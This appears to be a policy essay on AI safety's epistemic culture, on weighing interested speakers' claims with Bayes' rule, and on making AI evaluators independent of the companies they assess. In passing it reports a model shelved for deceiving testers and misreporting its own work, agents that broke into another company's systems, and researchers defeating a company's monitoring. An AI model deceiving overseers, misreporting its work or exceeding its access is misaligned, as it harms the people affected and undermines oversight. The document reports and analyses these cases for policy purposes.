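People keep asking the same questions partly because they learned to ask them together. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the safety field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads books and web forums about superintelligence, and decides to do good by working on AI risk. The student takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends evenings reading the same forums for ideas about making the models safer.

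They studied four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Each can reinforce the others. A forum makes a question seem important, a prize pays people to work on it, and career advisers send students to the organisations that employ the winners. Nobody has to exclude other questions for this to happen. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, officials may hear the same view from several places and mistake it for independent agreement.

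Many academic fields also have their own conferences, prizes and mentors. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately didn't examine AI ethics in the same depth, so their study can't show that the safety field is unusually closed. Better evidence of this comes from people who share the field's funders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and so left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

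For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mostly through one conference. The survey covered four possible risks, including biased decisions, the loss of human skills and human extinction. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed about how serious each risk was, which is surprising given the public dispute over AI risk.

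Participants disagreed more about evidence. They rated how useful it would be to study each risk with human subjects, for example by testing a remedy on users, compared with methods such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers rated human studies about 0.3 points lower than did social scientists and others who study AI in its social setting, but they still considered human studies more useful for serious current risks. For a serious future risk such as extinction, the study's estimates imply that technical researchers saw little difference between the two approaches. Technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines.

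Money, like training, favors computational work over studies of people. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study of people that would have cost $300,000. These are two people's figures, but the difference is so big that a field short of money will produce far more benchmarks than human studies, even if everyone in it values both. Cost had a similar effect on the testing of heart drugs. Another interviewee said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", although a participant who reviews grants had seen safety funders become more open to social research.

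The sample limits how far these results generalize. Most participants were academics in North America or Europe, few were industry researchers, and the interviewees were probably more enthusiastic about human studies than average. Bo and colleagues disclose that they all do such studies themselves, and they recommend that funders spend more on this research. They also assume that technical researchers undervalue these methods, but the survey shows only that technical researchers value them less.

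### Where the frames overlap

The concerns of the safety and ethics camps are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to society could make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, misinformation written by AI might weaken a country's response to a pandemic. *What Is AI Safety?* argues that the field shouldn't draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks.

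People can also support the same rule for different reasons. Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report the July breach fully to a regulator and to tell everyone whose data the agents had reached. Safety researchers would have learned more about the agents. Hugging Face's customers could have protected themselves, and security agencies could have looked for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Competition officials would have seen how much damage one company's experiment could do to another. Even someone who wants light regulation might prefer a reporting duty to a licence, because start-ups could learn from OpenAI's mistake without needing permission to build.

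The case for liability also holds under several framings. If OpenAI had to pay for the damage its AI agents did, it would have a reason to contain them better, whether or not anyone believed AI could cause human extinction. But lawsuits work badly for the largest harms, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe, and for the smallest, because few people will sue over a loss of $20.

Audits are harder to share because an auditor inside a company could check a model for both discrimination and deception, but would need different expertise for each. The evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have let in so far mostly study dangerous capabilities and misbehaving models. A company that counted their work as a full audit would leave out most of what the present-harms researchers care about.

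The frames conflict on some questions, such as whether to restrict open models and whether to sell more chips abroad, and no shared tool will remove the need to choose.

People who frame AI risk differently can agree on a policy tool and still disagree about its details. SB 53's duty to report serious incidents, for example, probably wouldn't cover a model that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants. Legislators could widen the definition of an incident without building a second reporting system.

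## How far should a speaker's interest lower our trust in a claim?

Most of what legislators hear about AI risk comes from people who stand to gain or lose from the legislators' decisions. That interest doesn't make their claims false. Judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Marc Andreessen could be right that fifty different state laws would burden a small company, despite his investments, and so could Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, when he says that advanced AI is dangerous.

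A speaker's motive hardly matters when people can check the argument for themselves. If a $5 million compliance cost would take 10% of a small company's revenue, that is true whoever calculates it. But a motive is still a reason to look for what the speaker left out. An investor could describe the cost of a rule accurately and never mention that the rule exempts small companies.

A speaker's motive matters much more when we have to take their word for a claim. Outsiders are in this position when OpenAI says that a model failed its internal tests, or when METR publishes a conclusion after Anthropic has redacted the evidence. They can't check the reasons for the claim, so they have to ask how likely the speaker would be to make it if it weren't true.

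### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns that question into a calculation. In its odds form, it says:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (probability of the speaker making the claim if it is true ÷ probability of the speaker making it if it is false)

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 mean 50% confidence, and odds of 3 to 1 mean 75%.

Suppose we have no idea whether a proposed rule would serve the public, so we start from even odds. A company then backs the rule. It would do so with probability 0.6 if the rule served the public and 0.5 if it didn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2, so the new odds are 1.2 to 1, and our confidence that the rule would serve the public rises from 50% to 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%.

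Now suppose an insider says that her company's safety tests are inadequate, even though saying so does her considerable harm. She would do this with probability 0.2 if the tests were inadequate and 0.02 if they were fine. She is unlikely to speak up in either case, but she is ten times as likely to do so if she is right, so our confidence in her claim rises from 50% to about 91%.

All of these probabilities are invented, and the answers change a lot with the inputs:

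| What happens | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company backs a rule | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| A company that prefers harmful rules backs one | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 40% | 7% |
| An insider makes a costly admission | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| The same admission, when it would also make her famous | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 67% | 18% |

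A company's support counts against a rule only in the second row, where the company is *more* likely to back a rule that harms the public than one that doesn't. Usually an interested speaker would say much the same thing whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio is close to 1 and our belief should barely change. Someone who concludes that AI must be safe because a chief executive warns about extinction is treating an uninformative statement as evidence that it is false.

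The last column shows why people can agree about a speaker's honesty and still disagree about the claim. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance before hearing the insider's admission would give it only about a 53% chance afterward.

### What makes a signal costly

Claims are easy to make, so people often look at whether the company or employee making them gave something up. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how such a sacrifice can carry information. In his model, employers can learn from a degree which workers are productive even if studying teaches nothing useful, because studying is harder for the less productive ones. The sacrifice has to be greater for the people it is supposed to rule out. Delaying a product is therefore good evidence that a company cares about safety only if a company that cared solely about profit would not have delayed it.

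#### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A company that sincerely feared AI could have made this change. If Anthropic paused and less careful rivals didn't, the world might be no safer and Anthropic would have less influence over what happened next. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei had recently said at Davos that AI was progressing too fast and had called for regulation to force the leading companies to slow down. If Anthropic no longer intended to keep the promise, it was also more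 honest to say so.

The change also let Anthropic keep building and selling new models in the year it went public. We would expect a company that had never meant to pause to drop the pledge at about the time keeping it might become expensive. If a sincere company had a 50% chance of dropping it and an insincere one had an 80% chance (again, invented numbers), our confidence that Anthropic would put safety ahead of revenue should fall from 50% to about 38%.

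The episode is better evidence about pledges in general than about Anthropic. A promise to pause requires almost no sacrifice until the conditions for pausing arrive, so the original pledge was never strong evidence of sincerity. The promises AI companies are making now are also weak evidence until keeping them requires some sacrifice.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did give up a release in September 2026, when it cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization".

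In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thought OpenAI deserved a fair bit of credit for the decision. The news came just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected people to claim that OpenAI was only trying to excite investors and the public, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The hype theory is also weak because, although calling a model frighteningly powerful might help sell it, few business customers want one that misreports its own work.

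OpenAI may have had self-interested reasons to cancel the model even if the cancellation wasn't a publicity stunt. A model that lies about what it has done is a worse product, so a company might hold it back for purely commercial reasons. OpenAI was also under pressure. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*, a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. If OpenAI had released a model it knew to be deceptive and the model had then caused harm, anyone who sued could have used the company's own test results against it. Holding a model back may also help a company keep its staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in remarks quoted in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* that the labs "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their employees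 won't leave en masse.

Shelving the model also did fairly little harm to OpenAI's business. A day after the news broke, the company launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. It planned to reuse the shelved model's base for later versions, so the training wasn't wasted. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it called its most capable model yet for complex professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers had waited about seven weeks and could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

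Suppose a company committed to safety would have shelved the model with probability 0.9, and one that cared only about profit would have done so with probability 0.5. If we were 50% confident in OpenAI's commitment to safety beforehand, its decision to shelve the model should raise our confidence to about 64%. We can be more confident that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved badly in tests, as OpenAI said. This is true under every explanation above except the publicity stunt, and OpenAI had little to gain by inventing the problem.

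#### Resignations

Coxon quit Anthropic in September after four months, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's employees have to stay six months to keep any of their shares, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Anthropic went public two months later, so even a small grant of shares might have been worth a lot.

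This is good evidence that Coxon believed what he said, but such departures can also be self-serving. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, argues that public resignations are often advertisements that clear the departing employee of blame or promote a start-up they are about to launch or join. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and that kind of fame can help someone start a new career. He now plans to work for a nonprofit.

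He also kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. When an interviewer at Stanford asked in November why he hadn't given them up, he called them "blood money" and said, "I like money, bro." People ridiculed him online, and within days he promised to give the whole value of the shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

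The ridicule of Coxon was mostly about hypocrisy, which is a separate question from whether he was telling the truth. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and called for political action to slow them down. If he had succeeded while holding OpenAI shares, he would probably have lost money, so his shares were a reason to believe his warnings about OpenAI. They were also a reason, though a weaker one, to doubt his warnings about Anthropic, because OpenAI might benefit if only Anthropic got into trouble.

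A personal sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but they can still be wrong. Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, and two of them confirmed it in public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's position gave him much less insight into whether the world will end. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. That admission is especially believable because it weakened his own case.

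Some resignations make no claim that a reader can assess. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February with a letter saying that the world was "in peril" and that staff faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He had no obvious financial motive, and Landymore reports that he hoped to study poetry. But the letter gave few specifics, so even a reader who trusts him completely learns little about what Anthropic did. Tom Cunningham, who later joined METR, was more specific. Before leaving OpenAI, he sent colleagues an internal message accusing the company of turning his economics research team into a propaganda arm. Because the message was internal, it is harder to explain as a bid for fame than a public statement would be.

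How much a resignation tells us also depends on how many people could have resigned. The insider in the earlier example had a 2% chance of making her admission even if it was false. If a company has 100 such insiders who decide independently, the chance that at least one makes it is about 87% if it is false and nearly 100% if it is true. Hearing that at least one came forward should therefore raise our confidence only from 50% to about 54%. The number who come forward is much more informative, because we would expect about 20 if the claim was true and 2 if it was false. Frontier companies have far more than 100 employees, so a single dramatic resignation is weaker evidence than it feels.

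### Investors, safety researchers and critics

The same discount applies to people who say the risks are small. An investor with stakes in many AI start-ups, such as Andreessen, might deny serious risks with probability 0.9 if the risks were small and 0.8 if they were large. Hearing the denial should then raise our confidence that the risks are small from 50% to only about 53%. Andreessen may have excellent arguments, but his confidence by itself is almost no evidence that the risks are small.

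Safety researchers deserve similar treatment when they raise an alarm, because their work would be less in demand if people stopped worrying about AI. Many took up the subject before it paid well, which suggests that they believed in it. But someone who has spent ten years studying a danger has a strong reason not to conclude that it was imaginary. Their reassuring findings are more persuasive because they go against this interest. For example, Redwood's chief scientist played down a danger that his organisation exists to study when he wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face breach rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

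Critics of the safety field have funders too. Anyone can repeat Strauss and colleagues' count of papers, so their funding from the Omidyar Network gives little reason to doubt it. The funding matters more for their untested claim that ideology helps explain why companies neglect everyday harms. Transformer, which published Jackson's article, is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so one would expect it to favour his proposal that governments decide which models are safe to release. An evaluator's poor rating of a company that its funder had invested in would deserve more trust, because it would go against the funder's interest.

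### When many voices count as one

If several people make the same claim independently, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Three speakers, each with a ratio of 2, give a combined ratio of 8, which raises confidence from 50% to 89%. If the second and third are only repeating the first, the combined ratio is only 2, and confidence rises to 67%.

When people share an outlook, their agreement can provide only limited evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the safety field's common training and reading would have led all its members to fear AI even if the danger wasn't real. However many of them warn of it, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.2, or 5. Someone who initially thought the danger 50% likely to be real should never go above 83% because of their agreement alone. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter asking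 for tools to slow automated AI development. The last thousand signatures show that the view is common in the industry, but add little evidence that it is correct.

Whether several speakers count as separate witnesses also depends on the claim. Coxon, Hubinger and their colleague Samuel Marks, who also endorsed Coxon's account, are three direct witnesses to what Anthropic's staff believe. They are closer to one witness on whether AI will kill everyone, because they have all worked at a company that attracts people with that worry.

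Surveys of the wider field help, but their results can be inconsistent. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be the more likely of the two. This suggests that even relatively independent experts are guessing.

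Agreement among groups that share a funder is weaker evidence when the money could have produced it. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant. If Redwood and five other Coefficient grantees all called for licensing, a legislator should count them as little more than one voice. But if two of them separately found ways to defeat a company's monitoring system, the legislator should count both findings, since a grant can't make an attack succeed. Andreessen Horowitz, the start-ups it has invested in and the candidates who repeat its super PAC's arguments should likewise count as roughly one voice against regulation.

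Agreement is most convincing when it comes from parties with different interests. OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators all say that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it is hard to think of a shared interest that would lead them all to make it up.

That kind of agreement may become rarer among nonprofits, because groups that now have separate funders could soon have the same ones. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes many nonprofits preparing to expand in the hope of donations from Anthropic's founders and staff.

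## Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

Making evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess would be better than relying on readers to discount what evaluators say. AI companies choose their own third-party evaluators and pay some of them. Economists have tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the evaluators, although in a very different industry.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

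Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator to make these auditors more honest.

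Under the usual system, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, the audits were nearly worthless. A factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples. The regulator didn't trust the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

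The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor got a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
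4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

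The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary), and the dirtiest factories improved the most. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern arose because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories could no longer count on an auditor to hide their pollution.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeating the measurements does little good if factories can still hire auditors known for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Other, non-experimental evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

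### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators probably falsify far less than Gujarat's auditors did. METR takes no payment from the companies, and many people became evaluators because they were worried about AI. But Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. His admission is believable because it makes METR's own work look less independent. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said she had heard evaluators worry about whether companies would let them back in, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

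Who chooses an evaluator like METR matters more than who pays it. Anthropic can let its agreement with METR lapse, whereas a Gujarat factory under the new system couldn't replace its auditor after a bad report.

Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are few evaluators, whereas the Gujarat experiment had more volunteer auditors than it could use. If only two organisations can competently test whether a model would sabotage its developer, choosing between them at random achieves little. A regulator could still appoint one of them and bar the company from dismissing it, which would provide most of the benefit.

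The appointed evaluator would also need a right of access, because an AI evaluator with only a public account can't see unreleased models or internal incident reports. A pollution auditor, by comparison, can learn a lot from a sample of waste water. Even in Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so factories could run their pollution controls on the day of the visit. An AI company could similarly tighten its safeguards during a planned assessment, so evaluators should be able to ask for records from before the assessment.

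AI tests are easier to repeat than factory emissions tests in one respect, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team, while a chimney's emissions change from day to day. But evaluators also make many judgments, and two honest ones can disagree about whether a company's precautions are good enough. Paying them more when they agree would reward conformity, which would be especially harmful in a field where many people have learned from the same sources. It would be better to repeat a sample of the tests and publish both teams' judgments.

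Factories in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. AI companies have less to fear from a bad report. More honest evaluations might still influence customers, investors and legislators, but they probably won't change companies' conduct as much as honest audits did in Gujarat unless a regulator can act on them.

### Accountants and credit-rating agencies

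In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the case as a warning for AI. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit and requires the partners in charge of an audit to rotate. The act also set up a nonprofit oversight board that decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them.

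Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change their audit firm from time to time. Congress didn't require this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Limits on evaluators' consulting work would suit AI well. They could, for example, stop Accenture from earning large fees by helping clients adopt Claude while its Faculty business assesses Claude's safety. Rotating evaluators frequently would be less suitable, because a new evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems and there may be nobody to replace the old one. It would be more practical to rotate individual staff within the evaluator.

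Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could effectively shop around for the rating they wanted. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake. This is consistent with money influencing ratings, though the agencies may also have differed in other ways.

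In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement requiring rating agencies to charge for ratings in advance. Borrowers could no longer withhold the fee because they disliked the result, but they could still hire another agency next time. California's new law on AI evaluators has the same limitation.

### What California's two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. They make California the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency can designate expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

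The table compares the two laws with what a state expert group recommended in November. The texts of the laws are from GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| Question | SB 813 | AB 1405 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company have an evaluation? | No | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits that check controls needed to comply with state law | Yes |
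| Who selects the evaluator? | The company | The company | The state should consider doing it |
| Who pays? | The company may, at market rates, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | The company may, at a reasonable rate | The companies, which would also pay a surcharge |
| Which ties do the rules bar? | Operational or management dependence on the company | Interests likely to impair independence, recent relevant jobs, job talks during the audit, and auditing one's own work | Ties that leave an auditor insufficiently independent |
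| Who checks the evaluator? | The agency, which can suspend or end a designation | The agency, which can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register | The state, which could revoke an auditor's licence |

Newsom later told the agency to work faster. His order of 18 September requires it to publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and finish key work on the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

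#### SB 813

A company might voluntarily hire a verification organisation because an audit could help it in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can consider that an audit met the state's standards, although this doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have gone further and presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Legislators were right to drop that presumption, because a certificate that could protect a company from lawsuits would be worth a lot of money, and companies would look for the most lenient certifier, as factories did in Gujarat.

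The ban on tying pay to results has a similar gap. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million whatever it finds, and expects the company to hire it again in each of the next four years. If a harsh report would cut the chance of each renewal from 90% to 50%, and the chances don't affect one another, the evaluator loses 4 × 0.4 × $2 million, or $3.2 million, in expected fees by writing it. The contract would still comply with the ban, because none of the current fee depends on the result. (These figures are invented.)

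The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help develop its criteria. The engineers know what an evaluator would need to see, but they also have an interest in criteria that their employers' preferred evaluators can easily meet. The agency should therefore publish what each participant asked for.

SB 813 requires verification organisations to report every year on changes in their funding that affect their independence. They can redact some information, but must describe and justify the redactions where they can do so safely. These reports could give the public funding information that METR's confidentiality policy allows it to withhold.

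#### AB 1405

AB 1405 covers some of the conflicts that the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard missed. It bars people from negotiating for a job with a company while they help audit it. If the law had applied to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the evaluator who was in job talks would have had to end the talks or leave the project.

The rule on past jobs is narrower and applies only to people who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had real responsibility for the subject of the audit. Someone who left OpenAI's economics team in June could audit its cybersecurity in July, unless the agency thought the general ban on conflicts covered the case. Auditors are also banned from assessing their own work, so if Goodfire helped to design the system OpenAI uses to monitor training, it couldn't audit that system.

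The bill originally barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), this was meant to prevent collusion. Legislators later replaced it with the ban on job talks during the audit, so an auditor can now start those talks the day after finishing. A longer ban might have put people off becoming auditors, since AI companies are among the main employers of people with their skills. A six-month ban limited to lead auditors would have been a reasonable compromise.

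Certified accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of AB 1405's independence rules, so they don't have to follow two sets of rules. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. But the profession's standards developed largely out of financial auditing, so the agency should check whether they are as strict as AB 1405's rules about conflicts common in AI.

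The law also makes auditors hard to check. An auditor has to describe the limitations of its work, including any important gaps in its access, but the law requires it to give this report only to the company. The agency may investigate complaints, but outsiders who haven't seen the report will seldom know there is anything to complain about. The auditor's employees can report misconduct, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation. Auditors must also keep their evidence for ten years, so the agency could re-check a random sample of audits. This would be much closer to what worked in Gujarat than waiting for complaints.

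The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the 2025 version partly because AI auditing lacked agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. Its members had an interest in avoiding audits. They were still right that the profession was immature, but the lack of conduct rules was a reason to write them.

### What the state might do next

Newsom's September order also commissioned recommendations for tougher laws, and he released the resulting report on 18 November. Its four expert advisers were the scholars Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Gillian Hadfield, and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive. Reich had advised the US AI Safety Institute. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the report proposes independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment,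 and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The group wants California to license auditors and to consider having state officials assign evaluations to them, CalMatters reports. Assignment would directly address auditors' fear of losing a client, but it is the more tentative proposal. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but did not say who would choose auditors in the promise CalMatters quotes. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

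The group also recommends a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. That could help researchers who can't afford computing power. But the surcharge would make each audit more expensive without making auditors more independent, and it would give companies a reason to buy no more auditing than the law requires. If the state collects money from AI companies through the audit system, it should first use that money to pay the auditors.

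Compulsory evaluation also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only trying to meet a legal requirement, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can stop companies from testing merely for show. Both could be right. Even a law that makes a company produce its incident records can't easily make its engineers volunteer the worries behind them, which is a good reason to let companies keep inviting evaluators on their own terms alongside any compulsory scheme.

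#### The EU code and the Frontier Act

Koivula and Tlaie note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out when companies that sign it need independent assessments. Companies still appoint the evaluator, and the code lets them go without one if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Some exception is probably unavoidable when so few evaluators are available, but this one gives a company that doesn't want an outside evaluation a reason not to look very hard. The EU's AI Office could close this gap by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and naming one when a company says it can't find any.

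In the United States, the Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. It was still a bill when Jefferson Public Radio reported on it in October.

### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. Five companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million in total, a range that includes the $71 million METR recently raised.

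An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which evaluators qualified, move them between companies after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has suggested that governments contribute too. Anthropic has also endorsed pooling money for evaluators.

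Once the fund pays the evaluator, a harsh report on one company no longer threatens the evaluator's income from that company. But if contributions are voluntary, the evaluator still depends on the companies as a group. A report that embarrassed only Meta would put little of the evaluator's funding at risk, while one that showed every company's safeguards to be inadequate might lead them all to stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund, which is probably the quickest way to finance it, but the fund would need a mandatory levy to last.

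Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the levy, because a company that builds its own data centres would pay much more than a rival that rents the same computing power. Total spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be a fairer basis. The people who run the fund would decide which evaluators got work, so they would need conflict-of-interest rules at least as strict as the evaluators' own.

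### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Tie it breaks | Ties it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None, but readers learn about the tie | All of them |
| Recusal and waiting periods | A particular person's recent job, next job or close relationship | The evaluating organisation's dependence on the company |
| Selling shares | Personal gain from a higher share price | Friendships, career hopes and donors' shares |
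| Pooled levy | Dependence on one company's payments | Access dependence and job offers |
| Random assignment | Fear that the company will hire someone more lenient | Access dependence and job offers |
| State evaluators | Dependence on the company for pay and appointment | Past and future jobs, and political pressure |
| Legal right of access | Access dependence | Money, careers and friendships |

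#### Disclosure can backfire

Disclosure is the cheapest and most common remedy, but it can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar. Each guesser got advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

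Advisers who earned more when the guesser guessed high gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the guesser knew how they were paid. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left the guessers worse off. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted, and others because they felt that the guesser had been warned and could look after themselves.

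Unlike these advisers, AI evaluators have reputations to protect, and other specialists can criticise their work. A public list of conflicts can also discourage people from acquiring them. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat disclosure in a report as a solution.

Disclosure is more useful when it goes to someone who can act on it. A manager who learns that an evaluator is discussing a job with the company being assessed can move that person to another project, and a regulator who learns that an evaluator's donor owns shares in the company can appoint a different evaluator. Evaluators should therefore have to disclose conflicts before an assessment begins, to someone with the power to reassign the work.

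#### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

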